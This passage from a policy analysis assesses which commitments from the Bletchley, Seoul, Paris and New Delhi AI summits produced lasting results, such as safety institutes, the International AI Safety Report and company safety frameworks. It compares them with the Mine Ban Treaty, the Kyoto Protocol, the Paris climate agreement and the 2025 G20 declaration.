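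A weak text with American support might lead to a stronger one over time, as Russell hopes, or it might become the standard that later hosts are afraid to exceed. The two-level option is also risky, because countries willing to accept the stronger level may move down to the weaker one, especially if their companies complain that foreign competitors have fewer duties.

Two-level arrangements are nevertheless practical at AI summits, where groups of governments have often issued separate texts alongside the main one. In New Delhi, India could have kept its declaration and added a second page for countries to sign, repeating the Paris commitments on human rights, safety and the UN. Fifty of the countries listed on the declaration had already accepted that language a year earlier. The main difficulty is that the United States might have refused to sign anything at a summit that also published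 the second page.

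## Which summit promises were kept, and whether they needed the two governments

The Bletchley and Seoul summits produced the results that have lasted best: government institutes that test AI models, a regular scientific report, and safety policies from a dozen companies. British officials did much of the work behind the institutes and the report, and American companies wrote most of the policies. The Paris summit led to an organization that is well funded without money from the US or British government. Most of the New Delhi promises are too vague to check or not yet due.

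The table grades each initiative by the four levels of result: a text, a specific promise, a lasting institution, and changed behavior.

| Initiative | Who promised it | What exists in late 2026 | Level reached | Dependence on the two governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes (Bletchley) | Britain and the United States, then others | Institutes or similar bodies in nine countries and the EU | Lasting institution | High, for access to American models |
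| Testing before release (Bletchley) | A group of governments and companies | Voluntary agreements between companies and the British institute | Specific promise, partly kept | High |
| International AI Safety Report (Bletchley) | Participating governments | An interim edition, two full editions and two updates | Lasting institution | High for Britain, low for the United States |
| Network of institutes (Seoul) | Ten countries and the EU | Ten members, a British coordinator and a first joint guide | Lasting institution | Moderate |
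| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 16 companies, later 20 | 12 published frameworks, some since weakened | Specific promise, partly kept | Low for the governments, high for American companies |
| Public interest AI platform (Paris) | Nine countries | Current AI, with over $400 million committed and $3.2 million in first grants | Lasting institution | Low |
| Observatory on AI and energy (Paris) | International Energy Agency | A public source of data and analysis | Lasting institution | Low |
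| Sustainable AI coalition (Paris) | Governments, companies and others | A membership group with no shared target to check | Text | Low, though Britain joined |
| Observatories on work (Paris) | Nobody in particular | A stated need for a network | Text | Low |
| Trusted AI Commons and Charter (New Delhi) | Nobody in particular | Voluntary initiatives with no named party responsible | Text | Low |
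| Frontier AI Impact Commitments (New Delhi) | Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Sarvam | First results due by the Geneva summit | Specific promise | Low for the governments, high for American companies |

No initiative has clearly reached the fourth level. Some companies have changed their behavior as the Seoul commitments require, but it is hard to show that the summit caused the change.

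### The institutes and their network

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best example of a summit promise that became a working body. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said many other countries then wanted to learn from the institute's work. The agreements partly fulfill the Bletchley promise that governments would test new models before release, but they are voluntary, so a company can stop cooperating.

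The American government kept its testing work but changed the emphasis. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, brought more than 280 organizations into an AI Safety Institute Consortium. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, NIST has since removed "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and widened its purpose to include innovation and the use of American AI. One of its six task groups still works on chemical and biological security.

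The Seoul statement of intent led to an international network of institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Dropping "safety" from the name may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

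In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, which Kendall had promised in April. The guide is for organizations that test models they did not build. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, make results comparable, and draw out everything a model can do, so that a poor test does not make the model look safer than it is. Three members also published papers on open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, Canada's about how much evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test first when money and time are short.

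This is useful technical work, but narrower than what governments described in 2024. The British government said then that the network would share information about models and monitor safety incidents, but UK AISI's account of the July meeting does not mention incidents. The guide explains how to run a test, but not which results should lead a government to stop a release. Companies are also not required to submit their models.

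The network has also helped smaller groups of countries to cooperate. Australia created its institute only recently, long after joining the network. In May 2026, Australia agreed with Britain to exchange staff and do joint research, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership announced in May 2024, adding work on security standards and possible joint evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Neither agreement needs American approval. If the United States left the network, the other members could still develop methods and train evaluators, but they would have less chance to test unreleased American models.

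### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio leads the scientific review that governments agreed to support at Bletchley. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that an interim version came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full report followed in January 2025. The review team then found that AI was advancing too fast for one report a year and published an update in October, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A second update, on safeguards and risk management, came out in November, and the second full edition came out in February 2026.

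More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. Britain commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The announcement gives no budget, but Britain appears to pay for at least the secretariat's staff.

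The British government kept supporting the International AI Safety Report after refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. The project does not need the American government in the same way, because scientists can review published research without its permission. The main danger is that the British government houses the whole secretariat. If a future government lost interest, the UN's scientific panel could probably take over some of the work, though with a different mandate.

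The report's influence on policy is harder to establish than its publication record, because it deliberately makes no policy recommendations that governments could be checked against. Australia's government republished the second update for a domestic audience, which shows some official interest. Before the New Delhi summit, Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect it to produce treaties, but that such meetings help countries coordinate informally. That may be true, but informal coordination leaves little evidence.

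### The Seoul commitments at the deadline

The promises companies made in Seoul were the most demanding of any summit. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes these passages and calls the last one "a strong pre-commitment". The companies were to set all this out in published safety frameworks before the Paris summit.

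Sixteen companies signed the commitments in May 2024. The Midas Project, an American non-profit that monitors AI companies, checked what they had published by 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. It found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

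The Midas Project compared each company's published policy with the components of the promise and gave the company a letter grade. The grades mainly reflect what the policies said, and partly what the companies did where evidence was available. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F, according to a press release from The Midas Project (2025). Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had missed at least one component.

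A company counted as "fully compliant" if it had publicly addressed every part of the promise, even with a mediocre policy. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. One small campaigning organization made all these judgments, so another reviewer might have grouped some companies differently. Another reviewer is less likely to have found general compliance, because several companies had published no framework.

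### From publication to retreat

Four more companies signed the commitments after May 2024. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023. Its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published nothing: the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, France's Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

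American companies were more likely to comply, even though the United States rejects global governance of AI. Nine of the 11 American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. France signed the Paris declaration, but its leading AI company had not kept the Seoul promise. The comparison is not quite fair, because the American group includes most of the largest developers, which attract more scrutiny. Even so, a government's signature on a declaration is a poor guide to whether companies in that country will keep their own promises.

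Some published frameworks left out things the Seoul text asked for. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the 12 frameworks. Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied a harder test in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause, which makes it almost impossible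 for outsiders to show that a company has broken a commitment.

Stelling and colleagues measured the documents against the standards of mature industries, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored written commitments rather than what companies do, and a company could have good practices and a vague framework, or the reverse.

In 2026 some of the strongest commitments became weaker. Anthropic's earlier policy required certain safeguards at each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place before a model reached the next level. The version of 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic argued that if it paused while competitors continued, less responsible companies could take the lead. It now presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole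 industry and promises to adopt only a shorter list regardless of what others do.

Anthropic's old policy allowed it to relax its safeguards in some circumstances if competitors did not have similar ones, though many readers had thought the pause was unconditional. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the new version more favorably. Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, and it now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic says it had met two of the goals in its new safety plan by April. Williams and Freund think a company should admit its limits rather than leave in place a promise it will not honor, but they worry that others will retreat from their own promises without becoming more transparent.

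The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the index using public documents and a survey, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. Several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades may therefore be harsh, but the changes to Anthropic's pledge are publicly documented.

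The retreat affects the most important Seoul promise, which was to stop if a model's risks could not be brought below the thresholds, whatever competitors did. If Anthropic's argument is right, such a promise is stable only if all the leading developers keep it. The Seoul summit's two host governments tried to solve this problem by having the developers sign together, but some signatories never published a framework, and neither government could compel them to. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Mistral still had none in June 2026. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models openly, even though their customers can add the safety controls they need. This objection to the grading is reasonable, but it does not explain why Mistral signed a commitment to publish a framework.

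Some of the same companies have since made new promises. On 9 November 2026, President Macron held a remote meeting, outside the summit series, at which seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed a text on independent evaluation and ways to interrupt a model. The announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The new text has the same weakness as the Seoul commitments.

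### The Paris initiatives

The Paris declaration announced a platform for public interest AI, and the clearest result is Current AI, a non-profit launched at the summit. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) describes a $400 million investment from France, other governments, foundations and companies. The non-profit funds datasets, open-source tools and other resources that it wants to be free for anyone to use.

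Nearly a year and a half later, its commitments stood at just over $400 million, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. It hopes to mobilize $2.5 billion over five years, but fundraising has slowed or stalled since the launch. In June 2026 it awarded its first grants, $3.2 million for four organizations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. This is less than 1% of the money promised, though grants are only part of its spending. It and an Indian government language unit also developed a pocket-sized device that runs AI offline in 22 Indian languages. In July it released an open-source chatbot that ten organizations built together in seven weeks.

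Current AI has staff, money and products, so it has reached the third level, but it is too early to say how many people will use what it makes. It did not need the American or British government, though it benefited from American money through funders that include Google, Salesforce, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations. A US administration that opposes global governance has little reason to stop American foundations from paying for language datasets.

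The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, opened its Energy and AI Observatory in April 2025, two months after the summit. The promise was realistic because an organization with its own staff and data had taken responsibility for it. The agency was already studying electricity demand from data centers, so it would probably have published much of the analysis without the summit.

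The other two Paris initiatives are harder to assess. The coalition for sustainable AI, which Britain joined, included governments, companies and international organizations, but membership does not show that a company has used less electricity or water. The signatories recognized the need for a network of observatories on work, but nobody promised to build or pay for one.

### The New Delhi initiatives

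The New Delhi declaration makes nobody responsible for the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI or the Trusted AI Commons. Countries may still find the Commons' tools and benchmarks useful, and India could make the Commons easier to judge by naming an operator and publishing figures on its use.

The companies' promises in New Delhi are more specific. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI among the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Three other Indian developers, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, also took part, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

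Under the first commitment, the companies will publish anonymized statistics on how people use their models, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Under the second, they will improve how they test models in different languages and cultural settings. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* reports that the usage findings are due by the next summit, which gives the companies until June 2027. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative in which developers publish answers to a common set of questions.

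Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes these as safety commitments, but they are much narrower than the Seoul ones. Neither requires a company to set a threshold for severe risk or to hold back a model. The second still has some value for safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first commitment of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy.

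At least one signatory was already doing what signatories promised in the first commitment. Anthropic had been publishing statistics on the use of its models in its Economic Index since February 2025. It could keep the promise by publishing another report in that series, but this would not show that the summit had changed anything. Comparable figures from companies that had not published any before would be better evidence of the summit's effect.

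### What compliance scores measure

Researchers were scoring non-binding promises long before the AI summits began. The best-known example is the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. After each G7 summit, it selects some of the leaders' commitments and looks for public evidence of what each member did about them before the next summit. Each member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and -1 for failure. The group averages the scores and converts them to percentages, so that -1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%.

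A high percentage on this scale can overstate how much members have done. If half the members fully comply and the other half have only started work, the average is 0.5, which converts to 75%. The score also depends on which commitments the analysts select and how demanding those commitments are. A promise to "encourage dialogue" is easier to keep than a promise to spend a billion dollars, but both can earn +1. A government can also score well for a policy it had planned before the summit.

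The number of promises is an even weaker guide. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that digital subjects accounted for 47% of the commitments in the G7 leaders' declarations in 2025. The share fell at the 2026 summit in Evian, but Bitter thinks its digital commitments had more substance. The G7 countries, including the United States, agreed to share data and work towards common methods for assessing AI models.

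The same scale gives the Seoul commitments a rough average score of 0, or 50%, with six companies at +1, four at 0 and six at -1. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, found a similar average, 52%, for eight commitments that companies made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

Wang and colleagues counted only behavior that the companies had disclosed. This matters most for the commitment to secure model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Companies scored 17% on average, but they may have good reasons not to publish their defenses. The low score is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check this promise than that most companies broke it.

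These figures are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The 50% for Seoul measures whether companies addressed each part of a promise, while the median of 18% in Stelling and colleagues' study measures how specific and complete the frameworks were. None of the studies shows what the companies would have done if nobody had asked them for promises.

### What would have happened anyway

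Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a 1996 paper, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, that countries often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. Voluntary promises have the same problem, and it may be worse because a company can help write the promise and then decide whether to sign it.

The Seoul summit probably deserves the least credit for the leading developers' frameworks, because it mostly turned their existing practice into a public promise. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, eight months before the summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks, and the Seoul commitments took inspiration from all three, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

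Those early frameworks may also explain the best evidence of changed behavior. In 2025, several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026). A framework should work this way, with the company adding protection before release when a test gives a worrying result. But if the companies had adopted such rules before Seoul, the summit at most made ignoring them more embarrassing.

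The summit probably had more effect on the companies behind the nine of the 12 frameworks that came after those first three. The commitments gave companies a common description of what to write and a deadline for publishing it. Without them, companies such as Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada might have waited or not published at all. By 2026 companies had another reason to write a framework, because laws in California and the EU had begun to refer to them. The Future of Life Institute attributes the latest round of fuller frameworks partly to approaching legal deadlines. The summit therefore deserves more credit for the frameworks that appeared by early 2025 than for later revisions.

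The International AI Safety Report is the clearest case of a summit causing something, since governments commissioned it at Bletchley and have used later summits as its deadlines. The summit's role in creating the British institute is less clear, because the institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier in 2023, and Britain would probably have kept a testing team of some kind anyway. The summit did give other governments a model to copy and a reason to link their institutes. Current AI falls somewhere in between. France might have funded public interest AI without a summit, but the event gave foundations and companies a reason to announce their contributions together.

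### Signing and taking part

The earlier work continued after both governments refused to sign the declaration in Paris. Britain kept running its institute and supporting the report, and later in 2025 it became the network's coordinator. The United States stayed in the network while telling other countries that it rejected global governance. Staff, money and access to models have mattered much more to these initiatives than signatures on a declaration.

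The two governments also contribute different things. Britain provides people and organization, which other countries could replace with some effort. Canada, Japan and France all have institutes, and any of them could coordinate the network or house a secretariat. The United States has authority over the companies whose models the institutes most need to test, and no other member can replace that.

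In September 2026, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The institute said in a letter that month that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By October it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was confident that the access would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

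## Earlier agreements that went ahead without the United States

Governments have made several large agreements without the United States, and some are old enough to judge by their results. Britain joined all four of the agreements described here. Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed tens of millions of mines. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty also from 1997, did little to slow the growth of global emissions. The 2015 Paris climate agreement has survived two American withdrawals. The declaration that G20 leaders adopted in Johannesburg in November 2025 was much less durable, because the United States took over the group's presidency a week later.

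### The Mine Ban Treaty

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may never use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. A new member has four years to destroy its stocks and ten years, with possible extensions, to clear its land. Canada started the negotiations in 1996 because UN talks on the same weapons required consensus and had produced only partial limits. At the final session in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text, so no single government could block it. The Clinton administration asked for several changes, including an exception for the mines that protect South Korea, and declined to sign when the other governments refused. China, India and Russia also stayed out.

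The members kept most of their promises. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 157 of the 162 current members say they hold none. Thirty-two have cleared all their known minefields. These figures come from the Landmine Monitor, an annual report by a campaign that Human Rights Watch co-founded, but the destruction of stocks and the clearing of minefields are easier to check than most promises governments make at AI summits.

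The ban also seems to have influenced countries that did not join it. The United States last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 President Obama limited their use to the Korean Peninsula. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price credits a network of campaigners with making governments ashamed of a weapon that armies had long treated as ordinary. Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the stigma also affected countries that had not joined. Its effect is hard to separate from military convenience, since American forces had other weapons that could do the same job.

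The United States also paid for much of the treaty's work without joining it. *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (Le Poidevin, 2025) reported that the United States provided a third of international funding for mine action until recent cuts, and that programs in six countries, including Afghanistan and Yemen, ended after the cuts.

American restraint did not last. Washington decided to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and in November 2024 mine survivors joined a protest against the decision at a conference of the treaty's members in Cambodia, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). In 2025, the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on American use, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia, all outside the treaty, have also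 used mines recently. Mines and other leftover explosives are known to have killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about half of them in Myanmar or in Syria, which is also outside the treaty.

Russia has done the treaty more harm than the United States has. For nearly three decades, members could tolerate the absence of the United States, a distant ally that rarely used mines, but several became unwilling to accept the absence of Russia, a hostile neighbor that used them constantly. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026, the first members to do so. They cited the "security situation in our region", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), which is more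 than a quarter of the number that all the members together have destroyed. Ukraine, still a member, is making and using mines in breach of its obligations.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol set limits on industrialized countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, which together came to about 5% below the 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits, and this was the main American objection. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President George W. Bush abandoned the protocol in 2001.

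The American exit gave other reluctant countries more power. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for at least 55% of the industrialized world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The US share was about 36% and Russia's about 17%, so without both countries the total could not exceed 47%. The American exit therefore gave Russia a veto. Russia, Japan and Canada used their stronger position to win more generous credit for their forests. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments had adopted it.

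Kyoto was a success if judged only by compliance. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016) that all 36 countries that took part fully had met their limits, nine of them with the help of credits from elsewhere. As a group, they beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but 2.2 billion tonnes of that was "hot air", slack that formerly communist countries had because their industries had shrunk after 1990. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it was withdrawing and faced no penalty.

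The protocol's effect on the climate was much smaller. Aichele and Felbermayr's *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012) estimated that the limits reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%, but found no reduction in its carbon footprint, which includes emissions from making the goods it imports. In effect, some of the pollution had moved to countries without limits. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by about half between 1990 and 2012. China passed the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006, before the limits applied.

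American emissions began to fall after 2007, but a recession and cheap natural gas explain most of the early decline. California and a group of northeastern states created their own carbon markets, which is better evidence that Kyoto influenced Americans. The EU's carbon market opened in 2005 to help its members meet their Kyoto limits, and it still operates now that those limits have ended. The EU needed nothing from the United States to run it, because it could pass and enforce the law on its own territory.

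### The Paris climate agreement

Governments designed the Paris agreement to avoid Kyoto's problems. Each country, rich or poor, sets its own target, reports on its progress and is supposed to submit a stronger target every five years. No court can make a country meet its target. Robert Falkner, in *The Paris Agreement and the New Logic of International Climate Politics* (2016), argues that this design accepts that domestic politics comes first and relies on countries comparing and criticizing each other's pledges. The design also made the agreement less vulnerable to a withdrawal, because no country's target legally depended on another's.

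President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, saying it put American workers at a disadvantage. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden reversed it three months later. The United States left again in January 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. No other country left during the first withdrawal, and many American states, cities and companies promised to keep working towards the national target.

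Before the agreement, projections pointed to more than 4°C of warming. Current national plans would lead to just over 2.5°C if governments carried them out in full, according to a draft text quoted in CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement*. The agreement deserves only part of the credit, because solar and wind power have also become much cheaper since 2015. Governments are also behind on their plans. Vasilopoulos's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* reports that the UN Environment Program expects 2.8°C on the present course.

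In November 2026, governments left the agreement's annual summit without a joint political text for the first time since 2009. The United States had sent no delegation for the second year in a row, so it could not block the text there. Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia opposed any explicit mention of phasing out fossil fuels. The EU, Britain, Norway and several countries that are especially vulnerable to climate change then rejected a draft that left it out. When the least willing participant leaves a body that works by consensus, the next least willing can still block a text, so countries that meet without the United States will not necessarily agree on a stronger one.

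COP31's failure to reach a climate deal did less damage than a similar failure would do to an AI summit. Governments still adopted decisions on separate agenda items, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), and an earlier commitment to triple adaptation funding remains, though they could not agree on how to measure it. Ana Toni, who ran the previous year's summit, said of the existing promises that "implementing it does not require consensus". The AI summits have no underlying treaty, so participants would have much less to carry out if a meeting ended without a declaration.

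### The Johannesburg declaration

The G20 declaration is the closest of the four precedents to an AI summit text, because it is non-binding, leaders adopted it at a single meeting, and four of its 122 paragraphs are about AI. The United States boycotted the summit, partly over President Trump's false claims that white South Africans were being persecuted. It also objected to South Africa's agenda of "solidarity, equality and sustainability". In a note on 15 November 2025, it told the hosts they could issue only a chair's statement, because no consensus could exist without American agreement. A South African spokesman called this "coercion by absentia" (*United States warns South Africa not to issue G20 statement at summit*, Buenos Aires Times, 2025).

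Several G20 members hesitated to defy the United States openly and thought the group should keep deciding by consensus, according to the Daily Maverick (2025). South Africa went ahead, and leaders adopted the declaration at the start of the summit instead of at the end.

Whether the G20 members at the 2025 Johannesburg summit had a consensus is still in dispute. *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* (Kirton, 2025) calls the text a consensus declaration of the 20 members who took part. Argentina, an ally of President Trump, was one of the 20, but its Foreign Ministry complains in *The Argentine Republic did not join the final document* (2025) that the others breached the consensus rule. In the declaration (G20, 2025), the leaders reaffirm that the group works "on the basis of consensus". AI summits avoid this problem because their lists of signatories are open.

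By going ahead without the United States, the other members kept wording on AI that the new American administration might have made them drop. The leaders wrote that human rights, human oversight, safety and accountability "must be addressed", and they recognized the UN's role in international cooperation on AI. Three months later, none of this language appeared in the New Delhi summit declaration, which the United States signed. India was in both groups. The comparison is imperfect because South Africa drafted one text and India the other, but the sentence on human rights closely follows one that G20 leaders, including President Biden, had adopted in New Delhi in 2023.

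Kirton counts 195 commitments in the declaration and judges most of them weak, since members largely promised to continue what they were already doing. He also gives a reason not to overvalue an American signature, which is that the United States scored only 27% for compliance with the priority commitments from the 2024 Rio summit, which it had endorsed, against an average of 70% for all members. Although it boycotted the Johannesburg summit, the United States gave $4.6 billion, more than any other donor, to a global health fund whose donors met in the city the day before.

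The United States then took over the G20 presidency and barred South Africa from the 2026 summit. President Trump said he would also stop all payments to South Africa, according to Castanet's *Trump says he's barring South Africa from participating in next year's G20* (2025). The United States cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Almost all of South Africa's development agenda disappeared. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has the AU successfully taken Africa’s G20 baton from South Africa?* (2026) found only one development item in the finance ministers' September statement, a promise to improve the process for restructuring poor countries' debts. Debt was one of several subjects where South African and American priorities overlapped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

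The institute also saw little resistance from the members who had adopted the Johannesburg declaration. By adopting it without the United States, they had shown that an absent country does not have a veto, but they did not defend the declaration's contents once the United States was chair.

The United States has not secured consensus as G20 president either. In September, China withheld support from four paragraphs of the finance ministers' text, so it was issued as a chair's statement. The foreign ministers' meeting in October also ended without a joint text. Ten days before the Miami summit, due to open on 14 December, negotiators still disagreed over parts of the declaration, according to RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026).

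The G20 may take up Johannesburg's agenda again in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. A British minister said the government looks forward to South Africa's "full participation", according to UK Parliament's *G20* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office wants to use the year to address global challenges "such as AI", as quoted in Bloomberg's *UK Confirms Burnham’s Former Fiefdom of Manchester to Host G20* (2026).

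### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty could do most of its work without the United States. Croatia declared in March 2026 that it had finished clearing its mines, and its people benefited from the clearance whatever the United States did. Cutting emissions is different, because one country pays and the whole world shares the benefit. Some AI policies, such as making hospitals report AI failures or paying for language data that companies neglect, resemble mine clearance. Preventing the release of a dangerous model is more like cutting emissions, since every country benefits and most have no frontier developer to restrain.

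The comparison with mines also fails because treaty members destroyed weapons in their own depots, whereas private companies own the frontier models. A government in Nairobi or Brussels can set conditions for selling a model locally, but it cannot order an American company to change how it trains the model in Texas.

American conduct also matters far more in AI than it did for landmines, because the United States had largely stopped using mines. Kyoto is a better comparison because the United States was then the largest emitter, but it probably makes the prospects for an AI agreement look too good. Germany's emissions cuts help even if the United States emits as much as before, whereas a single dangerous model from outside an AI agreement could cancel out much of the benefit of its members' restraint.

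Kyoto's experience also suggests that China would gain bargaining power in an AI agreement without the United States. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so China would be as indispensable as Russia was to Kyoto in 2004. It could demand concessions in return for joining, and the other members would have difficulty refusing. A coalition without either country would avoid this bargaining but would cover very few frontier developers.

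Stigma worked against landmines because the victims were visible, many were children, and the forbidden act was easy to recognize. An AI model is a commercial product that millions of people find useful, and the same model can help a doctor and a hacker. The summit declarations do not forbid any act, so nobody can shame a government for breaking them. Campaigners might do better with a narrow prohibition, such as one on giving an AI system control over the launch of nuclear weapons. Most people can understand that rule, and a government would be embarrassed to oppose it.

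Fear can also outweigh stigma. Finland and Poland took up mines again because Russia had never given them up. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. Like Russia's neighbors, each frontier developer faces rivals that could gain from its restraint. The United States and China see each other in much the same way.

Markets have helped some agreements and hurt others. Cheap solar power made Paris pledges easier to keep, including in American states after the federal government withdrew. Trade weakened Kyoto because members could import goods from countries without emissions limits. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer avoided that problem by restricting trade with countries outside it, but the United States supported that treaty from the start. In AI, the market mostly rewards companies and countries for using the most capable model, and a country that rejects that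 model for safety reasons may fall behind. Access to a large market such as the EU's could encourage safety instead.

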